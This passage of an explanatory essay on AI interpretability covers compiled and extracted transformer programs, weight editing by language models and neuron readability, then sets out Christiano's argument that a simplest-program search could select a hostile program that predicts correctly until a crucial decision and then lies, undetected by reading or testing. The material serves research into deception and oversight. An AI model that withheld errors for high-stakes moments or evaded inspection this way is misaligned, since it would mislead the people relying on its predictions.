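Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. A model that had to close lists with one bracket or two estimated the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model use only one. Both predictions were correct for the complete network. This is much better evidence of legibility than a plausible description, because they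 used their understanding to predict behaviour they hadn't yet seen.

None of these neurons came with a name, so the researchers worked out what each one meant from the text that activated it, which is the task Wentworth described. They could do this because the circuits were small and the inputs were ordinary code that a person can read. Interpreting each circuit still took a researcher about a day, and the team interpreted only three, which they had picked because they looked simple.

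The quotation-mark circuit was much more separate from the rest of the network than the bracket circuit. Its main parts had 41 connections, of which the circuit used nine, so a reader might have found it without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections, and minor parts that the researchers left out of their explanation added another 1,217. The researchers thought that circuit would probably be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

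A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect considerable improvements, but think sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its ability and its readability, so the trade-off between them isn't fixed. But they have not yet managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

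Symbolic systems have sometimes lost much less performance. The mouse-behaviour and rock-paper-scissors programs, for example, lost very little accuracy, but those were narrow tasks on which a short program happened to do well. A restriction can even improve performance if it matches the structure of the problem, as limiting the search to symmetrical sets did for FunSearch.

The FunSearch researchers had already noticed the symmetry in one of its programs, but designers who have to guess in advance which concepts a model will use may guess wrong. One synthetic biologist spent several months making a language model for DNA more readable, hoping to find a single neuron for each of two well-known 22-letter patterns. Instead, the model had a group of neurons for the patterns, with each neuron active at one position. Many of the model's neurons were easy to interpret afterwards, but the biologist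 could not have predicted which concepts it would use, and so could not have built them into a language for it.

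## Programs compiled into neural networks and read back out of them

A compiler can turn a human-written program into the weights of a network that carries out the same steps. The network's concepts are then known from the start, so nobody has to guess which ones training will produce. Some researchers do the reverse and turn trained networks into programs. Both methods express the same calculation as a program and as a network, which helps separate two possible reasons why code is readable: that it is code, or that people usually write it.

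### Counting the letters in "hello"

Most of this work uses *transformers*, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes every position in a text in parallel. Its *attention* layers move information between positions, and its *feed-forward* layers do calculations at each position separately. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to these layers. This RASP program counts how often each letter occurs in a word:

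```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

The `select` operation compares every position with every position and marks the pairs that meet a condition, in this case that the letters are equal. `selector_width` then counts the marks in each row:

| | h | e | l | l | o | count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | ✓ | | | | | 1 |
| e | | ✓ | | | | 1 |
| l | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
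| l | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| o | | | | | ✓ | 1 |

RASP's other main operation, `aggregate`, averages a value over the selected positions. Attention in a transformer also produces averages, so it can't count directly. A transformer can still count if the word starts with a special marker that every letter also selects. Each "l" then selects three positions, one of which is the marker, so a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere averages 1/3. A feed-forward layer can turn 1/3 into 3 and subtract 1 for the marker to get 2.

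RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since they think nobody could write one in any programming language.

### Tracr

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, that every layer can read and add to. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable, so the variables don't interfere with each other.

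One program compiled with Tracr calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", a variable called `is_x` takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1, and the program outputs their running averages, which are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr first works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an attention or feed-forward block, arranges the blocks in layers so that each comes after the blocks whose results it uses, and writes out the weights. The finished network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. Anyone with the compiler's list of variables can follow the calculation layer by layer.

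Trained networks pack information more tightly than this, so Lindner and colleagues used training to compress the 14 numbers into fewer. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a translation between the 14 numbers and a shorter list. Six numbers were enough to do the task essentially as well. A version with eight dropped the letters "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, and mostly kept separate directions for `is_x` and the answer. The directions for positions in the text now overlapped, which is called *superposition*. The researchers could separate them only because they knew which variables they had started with.

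Compression changed a sorting program more seriously. The program finds each number's destination by counting how many numbers are smaller. The compiled network has a separate slot for each possible destination and puts a 1 in the right one. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layer outputs and the originals was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. It seemed to store the destination as a single quantity rather than in separate slots, even though the training penalised differences from the original at every layer. The compiler's label for that variable was now wrong, which is the danger Wentworth saw in labels.

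Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability tools because researchers can compare a tool's explanation with the program the network is known to run. If a tool fails on such a small and tidy network, it probably won't work on a language model. Success is much less informative, and Lindner and colleagues call these tests a minimum bar. Compressed networks would be more realistic tests, but researchers can't be sure what the right explanation of a compressed network is.

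### Training a transformer that converts to code

Tracr needs a person to write the program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead trained transformers on data while restricting them to a form that converts exactly into Python. As in Tracr, each variable has its own part of the residual stream. Each attention head (one of several units that make up an attention layer) reads only certain variables, and it selects positions using a table that lists one value to look for in each case. Training adjusts the probabilities of the options for these variables and table entries and gradually sharpens them, as NLI does with its tokens. The conversion then keeps the most probable option for each.

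In one task, the input alternates letters and numbers, and the network has to recall which number followed a given letter. For "a 1 b 3 a", the answer is 1. The trained network solves this in two steps. One head copies each item to the next position, so the position of the 1 now also holds "a". When the second "a" arrives, another head finds the position that holds a copied "a" and returns the number there.

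Someone can read this in the Python code and run the code in an ordinary debugger. Friedman and colleagues report that such networks perform about as well as standard transformers of similar size on the tasks they tested, including sorting and finding names in text. They also call the programs easy to interpret.

The code is still unlike what a person would write. A programmer would express "the previous position" as the current position minus one. The learned program instead lists each case separately, so position 2 reads position 1, and so on, but position 9 reads position 0. A reader can spot this exception immediately, which would be hard in a table of weights, but can't tell from the code whether it is a mistake or a case that never matters. The variables also have names such as `attn_1_output`, which identify where a value came from but not what it means. The restrictions guarantee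 only that the network can be converted to code, so the code can be exact and still much longer than necessary.

### Extracting a program from a trained network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained networks without restrictions and tried to recover the programs afterwards. Their method, MIPS, works on small recurrent networks, such as the ten-weight network that finds the second-largest number. These networks take in one item at a time and update a few stored numbers. For each task, MIPS looks for the smallest network that gets every test case right.

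Michaud and colleagues explain why even these minimal networks have weights that look random. Suppose a network needs its last two inputs, p and q. It could store them directly, or store p + q and p − q and recover p by adding these and halving the result. Infinitely many other mixtures would work equally well. Training starts from random weights, so it usually ends at some arbitrary mixture. MIPS applies standard mathematical transformations that simplify the weights without changing what the network does, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

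MIPS also checks whether the values the network stores encode whole numbers. If a stored number is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, which are probably the numbers the network is encoding. MIPS then searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the network's updates and outputs, and puts them in a Python program.

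In the network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 stored states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, here the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. It isn't known in advance which cluster stands for which pair of bits, so MIPS tries all 24 assignments and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. With four bits, there would be 16 clusters and about 2 × 10^13 assignments, so more complicated programs would need a different method for this step.

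MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of the inputs and outputs, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The benchmark contains only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS failed to recover a program from about half of these small networks even though each had a correct method. All the inputs were lists of bits or whole numbers, so MIPS didn't have to work out what they stood for.

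### Replacing part of a language model with code

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) applied a similar idea to real language models with up to about three billion weights. They recorded which words each attention head drew on as a model processed simple stories. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a Python function to reproduce each pattern from the text alone.

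The researchers scored the match by dividing the overlap of the two patterns by their combined area. If a head puts 80% of its weight on one word and 20% on another, while the program puts 100% on the first, the overlap is 0.8 and the combined area is 1.2, so the score is 67%. The best programs averaged roughly 60% to 80% in the GPT-style models. A substantial share of heads scored below 60%.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced attention heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised *perplexity* by as little as 16%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so a 16% rise is like going from choosing among 10 equally likely words to choosing among 11.6. Replacing 30–40% of the heads didn't significantly reduce scores on question-answering tests.

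These results are less impressive when compared with deleting the same heads. In TinyLlama, one of the three models, deleting heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did, until about a quarter were gone. On the question-answering tests, GPT-2 did about as well with heads deleted as with heads replaced, until roughly half were gone. Many of the heads that are easiest to describe evidently do very little, often only drawing on the first word of the text. The programs did clearly better than deletion once the replacements included heads that were important to the models' performance.

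It is also unclear how well a program explains the head it was written for. For 96% of GPT-2's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's, the best match was a program that Claude had written for a different head. A program also replaces only the choice of which words to draw on. Ordinary weights still determine what information moves between words and what the model does with it.

### Weight-space programming

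In November 2026, the MIT researchers who reported that GPT-6 Astra could recognise Breakout from a network's weights argued more broadly that language models can read, write and edit weights directly, without the gradual adjustment of ordinary training. Takehi and colleagues called this *weight-space programming* and released complete logs of their eight experiments so others could check the results.

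Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorted the experiments by the strength of their evidence. The main ones were:

| What GPT-6 Astra did | Result | Maier's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a small language model that got stuck in loops | Score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1% | Strong, but only one run for each computing budget |
| Repaired a network that controls a simulated car | From 0 successes in 256 attempts to 1,024 in 1,024 | Strong, but one task and one edit |
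| Wrote a Breakout-playing network from scratch | Scored 517, against 25 for a trained network | Strong, but only one network |
| Named the game or shape that a network had learned | 7 out of 7 | Weak, with few cases and revealing input layouts |
| Named the language that a small text model had learned | 6 out of 6 | Weak, with confidence of only 48–62% among three options |

Astra's networks did slightly worse than trained ones on one other game and much worse on another. Maier points out that writing a network isn't evidence of understanding trained weights. For Breakout, Astra devised a rule (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and translated it into weights, which is close to what Tracr does. A fair comparison would include the same rule written as ordinary code.

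The evidence that Astra can read trained weights unaided is limited to small networks. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, notes that Astra worked from the raw numbers, without using software or running the network, only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Even that task may be easier than it looks, since a much smaller open model that Willison (2026) ran on a laptop, in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, named all three games it finished analysing.

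In a task closer to a safety audit, Astra had to decide which of two versions of a 270-million-weight language model had learned to flatter its users. It failed in all four attempts when it could analyse the weights with software but not run the models. When it could also see which words the models drew on in texts it chose, it was right in all three attempts, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

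### What the 0.016% edit involved

For the language-model edit, Astra could use software and run the model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, up to 50 times on batches of problems or texts. This model tends to repeat the same lines until it runs out of space, and 93% of its answers to MATH-500 hit the length limit. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability. On another small model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

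Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used the released logs to reconstruct the method. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one of each pair showing productive reasoning and the other the same reasoning stuck in a loop. It ran the model on both kinds and took the difference between the average residual streams, which gives a direction u that corresponds to looping. In the layers Astra edited, each neuron adds a fixed column of weights, w, to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Astra changed some of these columns as follows:

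new w = w − 6(u · w)u

Here u · w measures how far the column points towards looping. If u · w was 2, it becomes 2 − 12 = −10, so the neuron pushes the model away from looping. Astra made this change to 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers, 131,072 weights in total, or 0.016% of the model.

Finding the direction took 15 minutes. Astra then spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the multiplier by trial and error. Barry replaced that search with *linear programming*, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The constraints require a strong push away from looping on words inside loops and almost no push on words in productive reasoning. Among edits that come close to meeting them, the method picks the smallest in total size, which tends to leave most columns unchanged. Each calculation takes about a minute.

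| | Weights changed | MATH-500 | School maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

The "automatic" version kept Astra's choice of layers but found its direction by applying a simple repetition detector to the model's own answers, so it needed no language model for that step. It did nearly as well while changing an eighth as many weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is a special case of *activation steering*, a known technique for changing a model's behaviour by pushing its internal state in a chosen direction. Astra did contribute something useful,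 since the paper also found that the short texts it invented gave a substantially better direction than the model's real answers.

The experiment shows that part of an ordinary trained network can be understood. One direction in a model with 800 million weights corresponds closely enough to looping that a researcher can predict the effect of reversing it. But Astra found that direction by running the model on contrasting texts, which required it to know what behaviour to look for. An auditor who doesn't know what might be wrong with a model can't write such texts.

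### How readable individual neurons are

Researchers had mostly given up on reading networks one neuron at a time, because a neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the overlap that appeared when Lindner and colleagues compressed their network. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this picture is mostly wrong. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of neurons had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

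The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how weak a response one counts and on what qualifies as "one thing". For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Its current triggers look unrelated to someone who hasn't seen that history, but Cammarata would count them as one thing.

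In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by studying what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases its output is the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

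*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A model with readable neurons is still hard to read if too many of them act at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter for any given word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied that paper's test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model must keep active per word to predict text almost as well as before. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share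 falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. XCON's developers had the same difficulty with its thousands of readable rules.

### Format and origin

Writing a network as code doesn't by itself make it more legible. Anyone can convert a language model into a Python program by pasting in its billions of weights and adding some lines that multiply and add. The program would match the model exactly but be no easier to understand. How the weights were produced seems to matter more, though not simply whether a person chose them or they came from data.

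Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Claude could not use any automatic fitting, but after each of 50 attempts it saw how often the network had confused each digit with each other digit. In the best run, Claude began with line detectors and hand-drawn templates of the digits, which got 71% right. Adding detectors for loops and corners raised accuracy to 83%. Claude then rebuilt the final layer from measurements of the training images, which raised accuracy to 89%, and the run ended at 91.3%.

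Those later weights came from data, but they are still fairly easy to explain because Claude calculated them from measurements it had chosen to make. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* does something similar on a much larger scale. A program written by a language model fills 97% of the new model's storage with tables of statistics from a large collection of text, and a reader could in principle look up what any entry records. Ordinary training then produces a network of 103 million weights that uses the tables, and this network is as hard to read as any other.

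A weight from ordinary training has no such definition. Training sets it to whatever value reduced the total error given the other weights, so explaining it can require examining many of them. The same is true of code when a search adjusts its parts together, as with the setting of 0.99992 in one of EvoTrace's programs.

Training can still produce readable parts if the network's design encourages them. Cammarata studied an older image-recognition network in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Researchers had later improved the architecture to help deep networks learn, and with those improvements 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, even though the network's size and training data stayed the same.

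## Whether a search for the simplest program can pick a hostile one

DreamCoder, AlexNot and several similar systems favour short programs. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an idealised version of this preference would be dangerous. The shortest program that predicts some data might simulate a universe whose inhabitants have aims of their own, and who might deliberately make the program's predictions wrong at a crucial moment. Nobody can build the idealised version, but the argument raises the question of whether a real search could pick a short, readable program containing something hostile that a reader would miss.

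### Solomonoff induction

The *universal prior* takes into account every program that a general-purpose computer can run. It gives a string of bits x the weight

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x

The length is in bits, and no program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. *Solomonoff induction*, named after Ray Solomonoff, uses these weights to predict the next bit. The chance that a 1 comes after x is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x0 and x1 mean x followed by a 0 and by a 1.

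Suppose the data so far is 0101 and only two programs reproduce it. One has 10 bits and repeats 01 forever. The other has 14 bits and prints 0101, then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the shorter program, and the next bit is a 0 with a probability of 94%. If two programs both fit the data and differ by 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text, the odds are 2^20, or 1,048,576 to 1, even if both programs are millions of bits long.

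*Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges on every sequence that a computer could generate. Solomonoff induction meets this definition. If a 700-bit program generates the data, for example, the prior gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^−700. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gives to each correct bit in turn, so the predictor can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 700 times.

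No real computer can match this. For any predictor a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor expects. The weights also depend on the programming language. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth points out that the usual replies to these two problems conflict. The first reply is that computers can approximate the universal prior, and the second is that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulates, but computable approximations don't always converge.

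### Christiano's argument

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, introduces the argument with an example of how the shortest program for a job may work by running something else entirely. Xu imagines a version of the Python programming language in which people must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python's `exec` command runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is to type `exec` the long way and put ordinary Python after it in quotation marks. Such a program would bypass any safety features that the new language had and Python lacked.

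Christiano's argument applies this to universes:

1. A very short program can describe a whole universe. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules determine which squares of an endless grid are filled at each step, and the patterns can become extremely complicated.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent agents evolve. The program doesn't have to describe them, and the universal prior doesn't penalise it for running for a very long time.
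3. Some agents discover the laws of their universe and see that a short program describes it. They realise that anyone who uses the universal prior to make decisions gives that program a lot of weight.
4. The agents work out where in their universe such a program might read its output, and what data the decision-makers are observing. They write correct predictions of that data in those places.
5. The program keeps its weight because its predictions are right. At an important decision, the agents write a false prediction that serves their aims.
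6. If this program is shorter than the intended one, which simulates the real source of the data, the false prediction dominates.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then start to lie without an extra instruction for the switch, so the switch need not make it longer than a program that only predicts correctly. The agents inside the program decide to lie, much as people make plans that nobody wrote into the laws of physics.

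Xu estimates that a suitable universe might take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to specify, with a wider range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The rules of the Game of Life take about 4 bytes in the most favourable language, according to programmers who compete to write the shortest code. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8×8 square and 2 for where and when to read the output. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, since nobody has shown that any pattern so small leads to intelligent life.

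### Counting the bits on both sides

The program has to reproduce a particular observer's data, so it needs more than a short description of some universe. Suppose the data comes from a camera on Earth. The intended program simulates our universe and reads what the camera records. Much of its length may come from locating the camera, which requires specifying a place, a moment and a way of turning the state of a memory chip into bits.

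The hostile program can leave much of this to the agents, who find the important decision-makers and copy their data. It still has to pay for anything that could have turned out differently. If only one universe in a thousand produces agents who try this, singling out one that does costs about 10 bits. Here is how the totals might compare, with invented figures:

| What the program has to specify | Intended program | Hostile program |
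|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of a universe | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Where and how to read the output | 400 | 200 |
| Agents who choose to interfere and guess where the output is | 0 | 80 |
| This camera, out of all the agents' targets | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 680 |

The hostile program is 20 bits shorter, so it gets about a million times the weight.

The agents can keep their list of targets short. Xu suggests that they would care only about users whose programming language makes the agents' own universe short to describe, perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion, which would save 20 to 30 bits. If they also ignore all but the most important thousandth of decisions, they save another 10 bits. These figures are guesses too.

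Michael Cohen, another alignment researcher, replied that a program could take the same shortcut without containing any agents. It could directly describe "data on which someone is basing an important decision" and predict data of that kind. Both programs would then pay the same price for picking out this particular camera, so that cost cancels. In the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Cohen estimated the remaining costs:

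| What the program has to specify | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't started before they can control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to insert an error later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Hostile program, total** | **96** | |
| **Direct program with no agents** | **30** | 18–100 |

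The gap of 66 bits corresponds to odds of about 7 × 10^19 to 1 against the hostile program. Cohen later reduced the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits. But the ranges are wide enough to reverse the result, because the low ends for the hostile program add up to 47 bits and the direct program might need 100.

Christiano disputed several entries. The 15 and 5 bits together imply that only about one civilisation in a million would try to interfere, which he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also thought that for any program that searches possible worlds for important decisions, there would be a simpler one that searches for a signal agents could build on purpose. They didn't settle the disagreement, and it is hard to see how they could have, because nobody has written either program and an error of 20 bits in any row changes the odds a millionfold.

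### Whether the agents could control the output

Cohen's main objection is that the agents can't know what their machine is outputting. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can keep its calculations on work tapes and write its output on a separate tape. The agents are part of the calculations on the work tapes, and nothing that happens there depends on what the output tape contains. In Cohen's example, a machine with ten internal states can be in 80 situations, and in each it might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That makes 3^80, or about 10^38, possible output rules, and the agents can't tell which is in force, however clever they are.

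Christiano answered that the intended program faces the same difficulty. Nobody designed the camera on Earth to be easy for a program outside our universe to read, whereas the agents can design signals for that purpose. They could send their message through many channels, for example by controlling the most energetic events in their universe or arranging matter into star-sized clumps. If they have 0 and 1 the wrong way round for some output rule, the program with that rule fails to match the data from the start and drops out, but the hostile hypothesis survives through the programs whose rules they guessed correctly.

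This is a good reply to the claim that control is impossible, because both hypotheses depend on an unlikely output rule. It doesn't establish how much more likely the agents' rule is.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a further objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. On this view, the agents can influence the universal prior but can't predict how anyone would use it, because they live in a universe that a computer can simulate and so can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who does. They could predict how people would use a practical approximation by studying them, but they couldn't influence it, because a practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates whole galaxies before it predicts anything is extremely slow.

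One commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose whom to trust without copying the government. nostalgebraist answered that treating the agents' approximation as nearly perfect might remove what determines the outcome, because the approximation contains agents who make their own approximations. The commenter agreed that this was the crux, but thought that rough models of the inner layers would often be good enough, as they are for chess programs that consider an opponent's replies.

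### Whether they would want to

Even if agents could interfere, they would have to spend resources influencing a world they can never observe. Christiano said his main uncertainty was whether they would be motivated to do this. He pointed out that the effort could be small, because agents who act on the plan with only 1% probability lose about 7 bits of weight. If the hostile programs led by much more than that, they would still dominate.

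Agents with different aims might also cancel one another out. Xu replies that the weights fall so quickly with program length that one simple universe could have most of the influence, and that several civilisations could take turns at random instead of competing. Xu adds that the threat could disappear if everyone concludes that the universal prior is hostile, because nobody would then use it for important decisions and agents would gain nothing by manipulating it.

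Cole Wyeth, who used to reject the argument, partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction treats the predictor as outside the universe, so it doesn't assume that its data comes from a computer making predictions. Encoding that fact takes extra bits, whereas the agents deliberately look for such computers. Wyeth still concludes that the universal prior probably isn't hostile in practice, because so many conditions must hold at once. The agents' universe must be simple, produce intelligence fairly early and have enormous computing power to spare, and its inhabitants must care about other universes.

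### More data and less time

Solomonoff induction's guarantee seems to offer some protection. In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth argued that enough data removes the agents' influence, because a program that makes false predictions loses its weight. The guarantee fails only in special circumstances, such as when the predictions affect the world being predicted.

The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. In the 700-bit example, the predictor could be right for a billion bits and then wrong about whether a new machine is safe to switch on. Christiano replied that agents could save their errors for important decisions on which the predictor gets feedback too late or not at all. Wentworth's point still helps with ordinary, repeated predictions, where a few errors do little damage and the next observation corrects them.

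Another remedy is to penalise slow programs. A *speed prior* adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the time adds one bit. Xu thinks this might help, since agents need a very long time to evolve and plan. But the penalty for running 10^100 steps is only 332 bits, or about 42 bytes, and a fast program that predicts the camera well without simulating a universe might be far longer than that. A fixed time limit is more effective because it excludes slow programs altogether.

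Neither measure rules out a problem inside a fast program. Xu reports an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program may itself run a search and save time by accepting the first adequate result, even if that result is slow. The penalty then applies to the whole program but doesn't directly favour speed or simplicity in the inner search's result.

### Whether the problem is special to short programs

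Vanessa Kosoy, who also reviewed Xu's post, thinks the threat requires a predictor that prefers simple explanations, describes the world from the standpoint of its own observations, and can reason well about what other universes might contain, but depends little on the peculiarities of Solomonoff induction. Such a predictor could conclude by ordinary reasoning, without simulating the agents, that it is probably in a simulation, and then try to please whoever runs it.

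David Matolcsi (2024) makes a similar case in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. He imagines people asking an honest, superintelligent oracle whether to fight an alien civilisation. Any normal calculation favours war, but the oracle starts to wonder whether it is in a simulation, where that calculation might not apply. The oracle could be a neural network. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* says that Christiano's original problem also affects convolutional neural networks, which are often used for images, if they are large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life.

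If these arguments are right, choosing neural networks over program search would not avoid the danger. To avoid it, Kosoy proposed having hypotheses describe the whole universe, so that they don't need bits to locate the observer. Christiano agreed that this would remove one of the hostile programs' advantages but doubted that it would be enough.

He also accepted that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He argued that if a system's search finds and runs a program much smarter than the system itself, the system is using its computing power poorly, which people should want to avoid anyway. In the title of a 2022 post, Charlie Steiner accepted Christiano's conclusion and added, "It's not a big deal." The post is listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate on the forum LessWrong.

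### What carries over to real program search

Real searches differ from the ideal in ways that rule out Christiano's scenario as he described it. Xu estimates that a universe with agents takes 128 bits to specify, and there are about 3 × 10^38 programs of that length. A computer that tested a million a second would need about 10^25 years to try them all, even if it didn't have to run each one long enough for life to evolve. Guided searches are faster, but they rely on promising partial solutions. An evolutionary search would have none to improve, because a slightly wrong version of such a program would predict the data no better than chance.

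Most DSLs add further barriers. DeepCoder's programs cannot keep a simulation running. DreamCoder's language has loops, but its whole search stops after minutes. FunSearch writes Python, which can express the Game of Life in a few lines, but it rejects any program that takes too long. The data also lacks the information agents would need. Xu supposes that the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, including signs of who is deciding and what is at stake, whereas an ARC puzzle contains only a few small coloured grids.

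A found program could still contain a goal-directed process of a more ordinary kind, meaning a part that predicts the results of possible actions and picks the one that scores best. That takes very little code:

```
to choose a move:
    for each legal move:
        predict the position that would follow
        score that position
    return the move with the highest score
```

AlphaEvolve has already produced programs that search for high-scoring mathematical objects. These programs are goal-directed, but a person wrote the score they pursue. To behave like Christiano's agents, a program would need a different goal, and it would have to predict its users well enough to identify when a false answer would serve that goal. The second requirement would make the program longer, because predicting people's decisions takes much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's builders tried to write down,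 and Legg's theorem implies that a very capable general predictor can't be short.

No one in this debate estimates where the threshold lies for a narrow DSL. Code size alone would be a poor guide, because a program can use the knowledge in whatever it calls. A ten-line program that queries a language model has access to everything the model has learned, including any aims the model has, while a thousand-line program that only sorts and filters numbers has none of that knowledge.

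A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested an intermediate case, in which Solomonoff induction is limited to programs below a certain length and running time. The commenter noted that a similar limit on total errors would still hold, measured against any efficient program within those bounds. Another commenter replied that our universe takes far too much computation to simulate in the time allowed, so the search might settle on a program that is itself an efficient learner, perhaps with goals. Such a program could choose when to make its few errors. The first commenter doubted this, because a general learner that runs a second general learner is longer than the second one alone. The other commenter argued that a good learner may still be shorter than a description of a complicated world.

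This possibility seems most relevant to a system that searches for one program to predict many kinds of data. Nothing in a search for a function that sorts lists favors a program that learns.

### Whether reading the program would reveal it

Xu's 16-byte program is an extreme example of a program that is easy to read line by line and almost impossible to predict. Its text would give the rules of a grid, a starting pattern and an instruction to read one square at certain times, without mentioning agents. To discover the agents, a reader would have to run the simulation for an immense time or prove something about its future, and no general method can produce such a proof for every program. Testing wouldn't help, because the predictions would be right until the agents chose to make them wrong. Being suspicious of every program that simulates a universe wouldn't help the reader pick out this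 one, because the intended program simulates one too.

Small programs are much safer in this respect, because an error that appears only in special circumstances has to be written into the code. Suppose a search is looking for a rule about numbers, and none of the examples is above 1,000. A hostile version could give the right answer up to 1,000 and return 0 after that:

```
if(greater(x, 1000), 0, add(multiply(x, 3), 1))
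```

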